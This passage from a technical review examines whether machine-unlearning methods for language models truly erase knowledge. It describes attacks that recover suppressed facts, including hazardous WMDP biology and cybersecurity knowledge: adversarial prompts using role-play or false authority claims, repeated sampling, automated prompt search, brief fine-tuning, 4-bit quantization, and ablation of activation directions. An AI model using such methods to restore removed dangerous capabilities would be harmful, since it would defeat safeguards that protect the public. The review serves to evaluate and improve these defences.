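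So neither method moved further from the reference model. Both were already far from it with two authors, but 40 questions were too few to show this clearly. NPO's gap, by contrast, shrank from about 0.13 to 0.04. SPUL also did more damage to general usefulness, scoring about 0.23, compared with roughly 0.5 for the methods that changed the weights.

### Adversarial prompts

For the adversarial test, Gupta and colleagues used the 40 questions about two authors. They asked each question in eight ways, in four categories: role-playing, false claims of authority or special permission, rephrasing, and text for the model to complete. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third model, the judge, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

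Prompts that claimed authority or permission recovered erased knowledge most often, in about 87% of cases. Role-playing and text completion each averaged 80%, and rephrasing averaged 70%. Multiple-choice prompts recovered the least, between 45% and 70% depending on the erasure method. RMU leaked in 95% of the completion prompts, so a method can barely work in one format even when its average across formats is better.

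Prompts that asked for the full factual answer also produced leaks in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases. These prompts are hardly adversarial, so the models might have leaked about as much on the plain questions. Forget quality can't rule this out because it isn't a measure of what the model writes. Gupta and colleagues give no judge-based leak rate for plain English questions, so the difference between SimNPO's forget quality of 0.999 and its leak rate of 74.7% may come as much from the change of measure as from the change of prompts.

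### How many of the leaks are real?

The judge's scores correlated strongly (0.924) with a simple measure of word overlap. This is some reassurance, but a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. One of the researchers therefore checked ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven.

In one of the three disagreements, SimNPO's model described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, but in TOFU they are a florist and a game developer. The judge gave this wrong reply 0.739. It gave 0.646 to a correct reply naming the author's literary prize and 0.190 to another correct reply, so no threshold would accept both correct replies and reject the wrong one. The ten replies were hand-picked to cover different cases, so seven out of ten is not an estimate of the judge's accuracy.

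A bigger problem is that the study didn't run the same prompts on a model that had never seen these authors, which would still guess some answers. The only comparison is with the model before unlearning, at 87.5%, so there is no baseline for guessing. The study's main example of recovery is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, and another leak is that he is male. Anyone might guess both from his name.

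The missing reference score could change the conclusion a great deal. If a reference model scored 70% on these prompts, NPO's 72.8% would be 84% of the way from the original model's score to the reference score. If the reference model scored 20%, NPO's score would be only 22% of the way there.

Even so, some of the knowledge certainly remained. One NPO reply reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing, which could not have been a guess. The study shows that these methods left recoverable facts in one small model, but it does not establish how many.

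### Other languages

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, without any adversarial wording. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

This result is less encouraging than it looks because the scoring was different. Here a leak meant a score above 0.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer in the same order. A correct reply in Japanese shares almost no words with an English answer, and Gupta and colleagues don't say whether they translated the replies before scoring them. They also give no figure for the model before unlearning.

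Another reason to doubt the result comes from *BLADE* (2026), in which Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee measured ROUGE-L for reference models on TOFU's forgotten questions in English, using a smaller Llama model. These models had never been trained on TOFU's fictitious authors, yet they averaged between 0.38 and 0.41 because they wrote the right kind of sentence with the wrong facts. If models that know none of the answers average more than 0.3 in English, a leak rate below 3% probably reflects the language of the replies more than forgetting.

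Studies find that unlearning in one language carries over only partly to others. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that it carried over better to Hindi and Chinese written in Latin letters than to the same languages in their own scripts. Unlearning in several languages at once gave better results, including in languages left out of the training. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that, in three model families, forgetting often carried over between related languages and weakened across distant ones. Unlearning in one language can also affect a second language more than unlearning in the second affects the first.

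A likely explanation is that languages share some of a model's internal representations, but the model is better at turning these into answers in some languages than in others. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that when a model answered poorly in one language, it could often still answer questions asked in that language if it replied in another. The language pairs where this helped most also tended to be those where unlearning in one language did the most damage to the other (a correlation of 0.50). A model's failure to answer in a weak language is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the fact.

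*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that the scoring rule affects the results here too. Many facts that had nearly vanished when only the exact answer counted were still detectable when the researchers scored replies by meaning. None of the six methods they tested could reliably erase facts in one language while leaving them available in others.

### Asking many times

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, so the model gives the same answer every time. Chat products usually pick the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, so a user who asks again can get a different answer.

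Small probabilities then add up. If a model reveals a fact in 1% of its random answers, greedy decoding may never show it, but the chance of at least one leak in k independent answers is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^k,

which is 72% for k = 128. The first revealing word is often the main obstacle. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, show a case in which sampling one unlikely word made the model highly confident about the rest of the forgotten answer.

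Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. To estimate it, they draw n = 200 answers to each question. If c of them leak, the estimated chance of finding a leak among k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This uses all 200 answers, so it is steadier than drawing k answers once and keeping the worst.

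They applied it to TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Another model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Reference model | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The reference model reached 62.2% without ever having seen the authors, since 128 guesses at a birthplace or a genre will often include the right one. A rising leak rate is therefore not evidence of retained knowledge by itself, and has to be compared with the reference model's rate at the same number of answers. NPO had closed 69% of the gap between the original model and the reference with one answer, but only 53% with 128, so testing with a single answer made NPO look better than it was.

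RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. They present its near-zero leakage as a success, and it is one for a company that wants a fact never to appear. But the reference model, which lacks the erased knowledge, still gives the right answer at least once in 128 attempts for 62% of the questions. By that standard RULE goes too far, because its model almost never gives the right answer and so has learned to avoid it.

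Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how much the sampler favours probable words, and top-p limits it to the most probable words that together make up a share p of the total probability. Leakage on TOFU stayed nearly flat when p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, and rose once p reached 1. A company that controls the sampler could reduce leaks by keeping p low, but anyone running the model on their own computer can choose other settings.

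On WMDP's biology questions, repeated sampling also increased leakage from a model edited with RMU, but a model edited with NPO stayed at 26% no matter how many times the researchers asked. The NPO model had lost the ability to answer at all, and when the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, it chose that option more than 90% of the time.

### Searching for a prompt

Besides sampling answers to the same question repeatedly, an attacker can use failed attempts to improve the prompt. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a second model that rewrites the most promising prompts over five rounds, trying up to 4,220 prompts per question. On 400 TOFU questions, a model unlearned with SimNPO leaked 2% of the answers when asked plainly, 45% after 1,000 samples and 60% under the search. For NPO, the figures were 5%, 19% and 36%. Part of the search's advantage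 may come from having more attempts.

The leak rate in this test was 16.5% for RMU and 30% for AltPO, far below the 84.3% and 75.3% that Gupta and colleagues found with fewer prompts. The two studies used different models, question sets and judges. Rybak and colleagues considered scores around 0.8 too ambiguous to count as leaks, while Gupta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2. Gupta and colleagues' lower threshold probably explains much of the difference.

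The results of the WMDP search call for more cautious interpretation. The search raised one method's score on 100 biology questions from 32% to 93%, but the model writing the prompts had access to the correct answer and to changes in the target model's probabilities. With enough attempts, such a search might push a model that lacks the knowledge towards any chosen letter. Running the same search with a wrong answer as the target would show how much of the gain comes from knowledge.

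### Resisting prompts but not retraining

BLADE shows that a method can do well against all these prompts and still be easy to reverse. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues published it in August 2026. It makes the model uncertain about each word of a forgotten answer, but only up to a point. Uncertainty is measured by entropy H, which is highest when all V words in the vocabulary are equally likely, and the forget loss is the average over words of

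max(0, 0.7 log V − H).

Once a word reaches 70% of the maximum entropy, its loss is zero and training stops raising its entropy. Before each forgetting step, BLADE takes three steps to repair performance on the retain set. If that performance still drops too far, the penalty for further damage rises quickly and falls slowly.

On TOFU, the smaller model kept its usefulness and gave the forgotten answers an average probability between 0.002 and 0.015, depending on how many authors it had to forget. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues then tried paraphrased and altered questions, two adversarial templates, and strings of text found by automatic search. BLADE was the best or close to the best method on each. But fine-tuning the edited model on the forget set weakened its protection.

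That alone doesn't prove that the facts survived, but other details suggest they were suppressed. A reference model gives the forgotten answers a probability of 0.12 to 0.17, far higher than BLADE's. BLADE also trains only small add-on matrices called adapters, and switching them off restores the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that training stops as soon as the facts no longer show in the output.

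Rybak and colleagues also found a mismatch between relearning and prompt tests. On WMDP, NPO and SimNPO had similar relearning curves, but the prompt search succeeded on 60% of questions for NPO and 33% for SimNPO. On TOFU, the order was reversed. A developer therefore can't use either test to predict the result of the other.

### Models that recognise faces

Changing the answer format has an even larger effect on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using photographs of ten celebrities. Each method had to make the model forget three of the celebrities. The researchers asked the model to name the person in a photograph, reworded that question, asked whether the person was a particular celebrity, or added a hint about the person's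 career. The table shows the share of photographs for which the model gave the right name or said yes.

| Method | Name | Reworded | Yes or no | Name with hint | Name, retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 83% | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| RMU | 46% | 2% | 77% | 79% | 41% |
| SimNPO | 0% | 0% | 85% | 1% | 1% |
| RAZOR | 6% | 7% | 93% | 15% | 40% |
| SLUG | 4% | 25% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
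| Mmunlearner | 0% | 0% | 41% | 0% | 87% |
| HFRU | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 99% |

After SimNPO, RAZOR or SLUG, the model could rarely name the forgotten people, but it usually answered yes when the question supplied the name. SimNPO also stopped the model from naming the people it was meant to retain, so it had mostly lost the ability to produce names. The yes-or-no results may overstate how much knowledge remains, since a model that agrees with any suggested name would score 100%. Hints have a similar weakness, because they make the name easier to guess even without seeing the face.

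HFRU did best in every format while leaving knowledge of the other seven people almost intact. It changes only the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into activations, and penalises replies that name the forgotten person. Editing the vision encoder is not enough by itself, since RAZOR also does this and its model still answered yes for 93% of the photographs.

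## Does erased knowledge stay away after fine-tuning or compression?

Most unlearning methods lose much of their effect when someone fine-tunes the edited model a little, even on harmless text. Compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware can also undo some of these methods without any training.

### What counts as recovery

Recovery is evidence of suppression if the recovered facts were not in the fine-tuning data and could not be guessed from it, or if the edited model learns the facts faster than a reference model does.

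*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies the speed test to TOFU by fine-tuning unlearned Llama 2 models on the forget set itself. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, with NPO or by training them to say "I don't know" regained the answers quickly. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed the recovery, but retraining without the forget set slowed it more.

Even a reference model can recover some of the forgotten facts after an update that contains none of them. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) shows this for knowledge-graph embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing things and the relations between them. So only recovery beyond the reference model's counts as evidence that erased knowledge has returned.

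A small recovery is also ambiguous. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning tests on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points on WMDP, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, and an evaluator who didn't check their other abilities could mistake this for resistance to relearning.

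### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

In the test described earlier, Deeb and Roger make a model unlearn a set of independent facts, fine-tune it on four fifths of them (T), and test it on the remaining fifth (V). T provides no information about V, so accuracy on V well above guessing means that the model still held those facts after unlearning.

Deeb and Roger applied the test to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. Their datasets included twentieth-century events paired with their years, MMLU questions split into subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each run used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a method couldn't succeed just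 by impairing the model's answers in one format.

They measured the result with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after retraining).

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets when the model lost no more than 5% of its retain-set accuracy in unlearning. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because the original and unlearned models' scores both include lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the recovery rate is 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from each score leaves 55 and 45.4 points, which lowers the rate to 83%.

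On the set of historical years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU unlearning until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence than a high one, because retraining on T can undo a general tendency to withhold answers but might not help if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network. Deeb and Roger tested a difficult case. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some birthdays and keep others by changing only the second half, so the unlearned ones were certainly still in the model. Accuracy on those fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

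Xiao and colleagues compare methods using models that had nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten facts before retraining, because a model that starts lower has more to regain.

### Facts taught just before unlearning

Deeb and Roger got a different result with their fourth set, which consisted of randomly generated names and birth years. The model could not have known these facts, so they first fine-tuned it on them, as in TOFU. After unlearning with gradient ascent or incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, but it stayed high for RMU.

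A recovery rate below 35% may mean that almost nothing was recovered. Deeb and Roger ran the same retraining on a model that had never learned the birthdays, and it scored up to 31.2% on V. If the model that knew them scored nearly 100%, a model that never learned them would have a recovery rate of up to about 31%.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Unlearning may then only have to undo these recent changes, which would explain why TOFU results can be too optimistic. The evidence comes from a single dataset, and random birthdays might also be easier to erase because, unlike most facts, they have no connection to anything else the model knows.

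### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested how little fine-tuning it takes to recover hazardous knowledge. They used Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on WMDP biology before any unlearning. They tested the unlearning methods RMU and NPO, as well as ordinary safety training, which taught the model to prefer refusing questions on the same subjects over answering them.

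| WMDP biology score | RMU | NPO | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

Ten examples from the retain set restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed and about two thirds of what NPO had removed. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully.

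The ten examples came from a retain set meant to cover neighbouring material such as general biology, so their subject was related to the hazardous knowledge, although Łucki and colleagues describe them as unrelated. But ten texts without hazardous content could hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions. In their test of K-FADE, described earlier, McKinney and colleagues also restored RMU's lost accuracy with Wikipedia articles alone.

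Łucki and colleagues also ran an experiment that involved no training. They looked for weights that mattered for the hazardous questions but not for general ability, and deleted them. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score to 54.0%. Deleting weights doesn't add knowledge of biology, so those weights had probably been blocking knowledge the model still had.

They conclude that unlearning has the same weaknesses as safety training. In the fine-tuning tests, RMU was easier to reverse than safety training and NPO was harder, so you can't tell from the name "unlearning" how durable a method's effect will be.

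### Comparing attacks on prompts, activations and weights

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They applied eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology to Llama 3 8B and saved models at several stages. Including one model released by others, they had 65 models to test. They then tried 11 ways of recovering the knowledge, five that searched for prompts and six that altered activations or weights.

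The table shows the best model from five of the methods. The original model scored 70%.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best activation or weight attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning was especially effective, although no run used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. It raised the score by more than 30 points for every method that had kept the model useful. A single step on 64 examples added over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

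TAR, which trains a model to withstand tampering, was the exception, but the resulting model's general usefulness was poor. It scored 0.12 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and its writing was often not fluent.

Some of the fine-tuning runs used papers from the forget set, and the comparison had no reference model, so new learning may explain part of the gains. It is unlikely to explain most of them, because they appeared after so few steps.

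The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt search on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what a better prompt might reveal, but Rybak and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably rank methods by their resistance to prompts.

### Accidental recovery

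A user can accidentally restore erased knowledge by fine-tuning a model on data that contains none of the forgotten material. Researchers call this benign relearning. In one early example, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that when fine-tuning on harmless text restores erased knowledge, shared sentence structure matters more than shared topic. The paper re-examines BLUR, a benchmark whose results had supported the topic explanation. BLUR trained models for one pass through each dataset, so they got more training steps on larger datasets. It also measured recovery only at the end of training, although recovery often peaked earlier. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the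 peak, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In one of three comparisons, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text on the right topic.

They then used TOFU to separate topic from structure. They made a Llama 2 model forget ten authors and tested it on questions that gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions with the same structure as the test questions, but only about different authors.

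Fine-tuning on full-name questions about other authors consistently restored more of the forgotten names than fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten authors themselves. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about other authors restored the names quickly, while those about the forgotten authors restored none. This is strong evidence of suppression, because the questions about other authors didn't contain the forgotten names, and a name counted as restored only if the model gave it in full. The questions about the forgotten authors did contain the names, which also seems to weaken the explanation that training on the same topic restores them.

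Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name that follows. Unlearning reduced the probability of the template more than that of the name. Fine-tuning on other sentences with the same template makes the template likely again, and the model can then produce the name.

A test of this explanation used GPT-4o to reword the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, so training could no longer lower the forget loss mainly by suppressing one template. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, fine-tuning did not bring the names back. The rewording also reduced side effects, because the model needed fewer steps to forget.

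The result is convincing for TOFU, where questions and answers follow unusually rigid patterns, but it is less clear how much structure explains elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues measure structural similarity by counting the character changes needed to turn one sentence into another. On this scale, where 1 means identical, all the BLUR datasets scored between 0.17 and 0.23 for similarity to the forgotten material, and such small differences can't explain much on their own. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how text on a related topic can restore forgotten material, but the account applies only to knowledge the model gained through fine-tuning.

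Both explanations could be partly right, which makes accidental recovery hard to prevent. A company that offers fine-tuning can reject data about a forbidden subject, but it can't easily reject every harmless dataset whose sentences resemble the forget set.

### How many recovered answers are genuine?

Most of these results rely on multiple-choice scores, and a rising score doesn't always mean the model can explain or use what it has recovered. One independent experiment in 2026 examined this by fine-tuning six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems. The problems contain no biology, so any biology knowledge the models regained must have survived unlearning.

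| Method | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU, a variant of NPO | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

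The biology score rose for all six methods after fine-tuning. For the method in the last row, the MMLU score also rose by about 30 points, so fine-tuning had probably repaired a broken model rather than restored biology knowledge in particular. The other five methods' gains were more specific to biology, although the gain for IDK-AP was small.

The experimenter also read the models' written answers, mainly after a different intervention that removed a direction from the activations of the two RMU models. For questions that the models answered wrongly before this intervention and correctly after it, the reasoning supported the correct option in only 40% of cases for one model and 47% for the other. In the rest, the text contradicted the chosen option, made no sense or gave no support for it. The experimenter found a similar pattern in a smaller check after the mathematics fine-tuning.

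For comparison, when the same two models had answered correctly both before and after the intervention, their reasoning supported the answer in only 63% and 60% of cases. Unlearning had therefore left them generally worse at explaining their answers, so part of the incoherence is unrelated to whether the recovered knowledge is real. The samples were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

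Łucki and colleagues searched for text that would recover erased knowledge when placed before a question. The best strings restored most of the RMU model's multiple-choice score but did not always restore its ability to hold a conversation. A multiple-choice score can show that information has survived, but the model may give less practical help than the score suggests.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

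Developers usually store each of a model's weights in 16 bits. Quantization reduces this, often to eight or four bits, so that the model needs less memory. Each weight must then take one of a smaller set of values, and the simplest method rounds it to the nearest one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, explain how this can erase the unlearning itself. (They are a different team from the one that designed NPO.) For a group of weights w and N bits, the distance between neighbouring values is

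Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

If the largest weight is 200, four-bit quantization rounds weights to values 25 apart, and eight-bit quantization rounds them to values about 1.56 apart. Suppose unlearning changes one weight from 40 to 44. With four bits, both numbers round to 50, so the change disappears. With eight bits, 40 becomes 40.6 and 44 becomes 43.75, so most of the change remains.

Rounding doesn't always remove a small change to a weight. With four bits, 37 rounds to 25 and 38 rounds to 50, so a small change can move a weight across a nearby boundary. But if weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a change of 1% of the gap between rounded values moves only about 1% of them across. The other 99% round to the same values as in the original model, which still has the knowledge. *QUAIL* (2026) gives much the same explanation.

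Unlearning is often designed to change a model only slightly, because larger changes damage other abilities. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Zhang and colleagues note that MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and books, uses a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵, whereas the main training of Llama 3 8B used 3 × 10⁻⁴.

The effect was tested on the MUSE benchmark. One of its measures prompts a model with the start of a passage from the Harry Potter novels it was meant to forget and scores how closely its continuation matches the real text.

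| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Reference model | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, trained on retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL retain loss | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, trained on retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| NPO, KL retain loss | 12.4 | 70.9 |

Three of the four unlearned models reproduced most of the text again after 4-bit rounding. The reference model's score barely changed, so rounding alone doesn't make a model recite the books. On average across the methods that used a retain loss, models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% at four bits. Rounding to eight bits made little difference, and two more sophisticated 4-bit techniques gave results similar to simple rounding.

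### Later tests of compression

Attempts to repeat this finding have had mixed results. In a small independent replication on TOFU, storing Llama 3.1 8B in four bits raised the average probability of the forgotten answers from 0.07 to 0.65 after RMU, but only from 0.09 to 0.21 after SimNPO. A reference model gave them a probability of 0.10. SimNPO had changed the weights more than RMU had, which fits the rounding explanation.

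Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, ran the same kinds of methods on MUSE and got a different result. None of their models trained with a retain loss reproduced more of the forgotten text after 4-bit rounding. For NPO with a KL retain loss, the score on the novels fell from 51.4 to 38.7. Several of these models had forgotten little before rounding, so there was less unlearning to undo. But gradient ascent with the same retain loss had reduced the score to zero, and it stayed at zero after rounding. Abitante and colleagues present their results as consistent with the rounding explanation, although the results mainly show a loss of general usefulness.

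In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) studied models whose unlearning is stored in adapters, which are small add-on matrices. On TOFU, rounding only the adapters to 4 bits raised accuracy on forgotten questions from 0.028 to 0.262 for gradient ascent and from 0.008 to 0.151 for a version with a retain loss. The effect did not appear when they merged the adapters into the main weights and used a common 4-bit format.

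Khan and Sohel also conclude that 8-bit rounding preserves unlearning, because every method scored exactly zero on forgotten questions after rounding. But three of those methods had failed to unlearn, scoring between 0.57 and 0.64 before rounding. Their drop to zero suggests that the simulated rounding disrupted the models, so this experiment can't show that rounding preserves unlearning.

The most direct remedy is to make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. For NPO with a KL retain loss, this reduced the 4-bit model's score on the novels from 70.9 to 16.1, but also lowered its score on the material it was meant to keep from 50.4 to 34.9. The results depended heavily on the settings.

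Abitante and colleagues instead trained adapters at a high learning rate and merged them into the model before rounding. With NPO and ordinary training on the retain set, usefulness on the novels' retain set fell by less than two points at four bits, compared with about ten when they updated all the weights. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by altering activations, reports no consistent recovery at eight or four bits, though the model lost some usefulness at four.

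*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the failures to solutions where a slight shift of the weights in certain directions brings the forgotten text back. Its method looks for weights at which forgetting survives such shifts. Khan and Sohel simulated 4-bit rounding during unlearning, with a similar aim. Their model's accuracy on forgotten questions stayed below 0.05 after rounding, but its accuracy on the questions it was meant to retain was also below 0.05, compared with 0.52 for plain gradient ascent.

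## What is inside a model that appears to have forgotten?

Fine-tuning can show that supposedly erased knowledge was still in a model, but it can't show where the knowledge was or what suppressed it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked inside public models unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

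### Scoring the written answer

A standard WMDP test shows the model a question with four lettered options and counts the letter with the highest probability as its answer. To answer correctly, the model has to recall the fact, match it to an option and produce that option's letter. If unlearning disrupts any of these steps, the score falls towards 25%.

Shone and Dunlap also used likelihood scoring, which does without the letters. The tester takes the text of each option and multiplies the probabilities the model gives to its successive tokens:

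P(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The option with the highest product counts as the model's answer. Suppose the right answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.02 and 0.5, and the best wrong answer has two with 0.01 and 0.2. The products are 0.01 and 0.002, so the right answer ranks first even though the model would rarely write it. (Longer answers get lower products, so testers often correct for length.)

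Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a detailed Chinese news article about the study. Guessing would put the right answer first a quarter of the time. Correct options may read more naturally than wrong ones, and WMDP has no reference model to show how much this raises their ranking. But the effect would have to be large to explain why these models ranked the right answer first on most of the questions.

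Other experiments confirm that a model can choose wrong answers on a multiple-choice test while its knowledge is intact. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% by editing activations while the model ran, and its MMLU score fell by less than a point. The method didn't change the weights, so they still held everything they had before.

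Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, got a similar result without editing the model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement implying that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features for harm and refusal were keeping some attention heads from attending to the correct option. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

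### When the topic sets off a disturbance

Shone and Dunlap found two mechanisms behind the low scores. In one, cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger and makes the model's computation break down. The methods that looked most successful on the lettered test worked this way. The breakdown is a side effect of training, and nothing suggests that the models were deliberately underperforming.

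A 2024 analysis of RMU had already described a simple version of this mechanism. (*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, the 2026 experiment that fine-tuned unlearned models on school mathematics, credits the method to Arditi and Chughtai.) RMU trains a model to move its activations on hazardous text towards one large random vector. In an RMU version of Zephyr-7B, activations on hazardous prompts stayed close to the original model's until layer 8, the layer targeted in training. There they became much longer, as if the same large vector had been added to all of them.

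A small example shows why this wrecks the output. Suppose two questions produce the activations (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the model adds 50 × (0.6, 0.8) = (30, 40) to both, giving (31, 42) and (32, 41). Language models usually rescale activations to a standard size before the next layer processes them. Rescaled to length 1, these become about (0.59, 0.80) and (0.62, 0.79), which later layers can barely distinguish.

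The difference is still there, however. Along the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the added vector, the questions score −0.4 and 1.0 both before and after the addition. Directional ablation of the added vector makes that difference visible again and removes only the activations' components along that vector.

The 2024 analysis did this to the real model. It estimated the added vector separately for biology and cybersecurity, by subtracting the original model's average activation on hazardous prompts from the edited model's, and then ablated both directions. The model wrote coherent text again and regained about 71% of its lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity.

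The rest of the gap may come from damage that ablation can't repair. RMU changes what certain neurons add to the activations, so neurons that once helped with hazardous questions may now only contribute to the disturbance. The evidence for this from the analysis is suggestive but not conclusive. The damage fell far short of removing the knowledge, since Łucki and colleagues later restored 92% of the lost biology accuracy by fine-tuning on ten examples.

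Shone and Dunlap found that cybersecurity questions similarly moved the activations in a common direction in models unlearned with K-FADE and with CUT, the early form of RMU. (*Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats CUT and RMU as two names for one method.) According to 凤凰网, removing that one direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

This is strong evidence of suppression. Removing one direction in the same way for every question can't supply the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the knowledge must have been elsewhere in the model. The starting figures also show that a tester who relied on likelihoods alone would have greatly overestimated how much knowledge was gone, because these models ranked the right answer first less than half the time.

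The subject of the surrounding text, rather than the question itself, seems to trigger the disturbance. In an example from *RA²* (2026), a model edited with RMU was asked which blood cells carry oxygen, in a context about biosecurity. The original model correctly named red blood cells, but the edited one produced an irrelevant fragment about people involved in accidents.

Putting a harmless MMLU question before each hazardous one did not stop the disturbance. The RMU model scored 27.7% in both biology and cybersecurity, compared with 27.3% and 26.7% without the harmless question.

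McKinney and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared edited models with the original across many texts. RMU and K-FADE changed the model radically on a few texts and very little on most, whereas ELM changed it slightly on nearly all of them. K-FADE changed it most on texts about cell biology, virology and genetics.

### When the answer is blocked near the output

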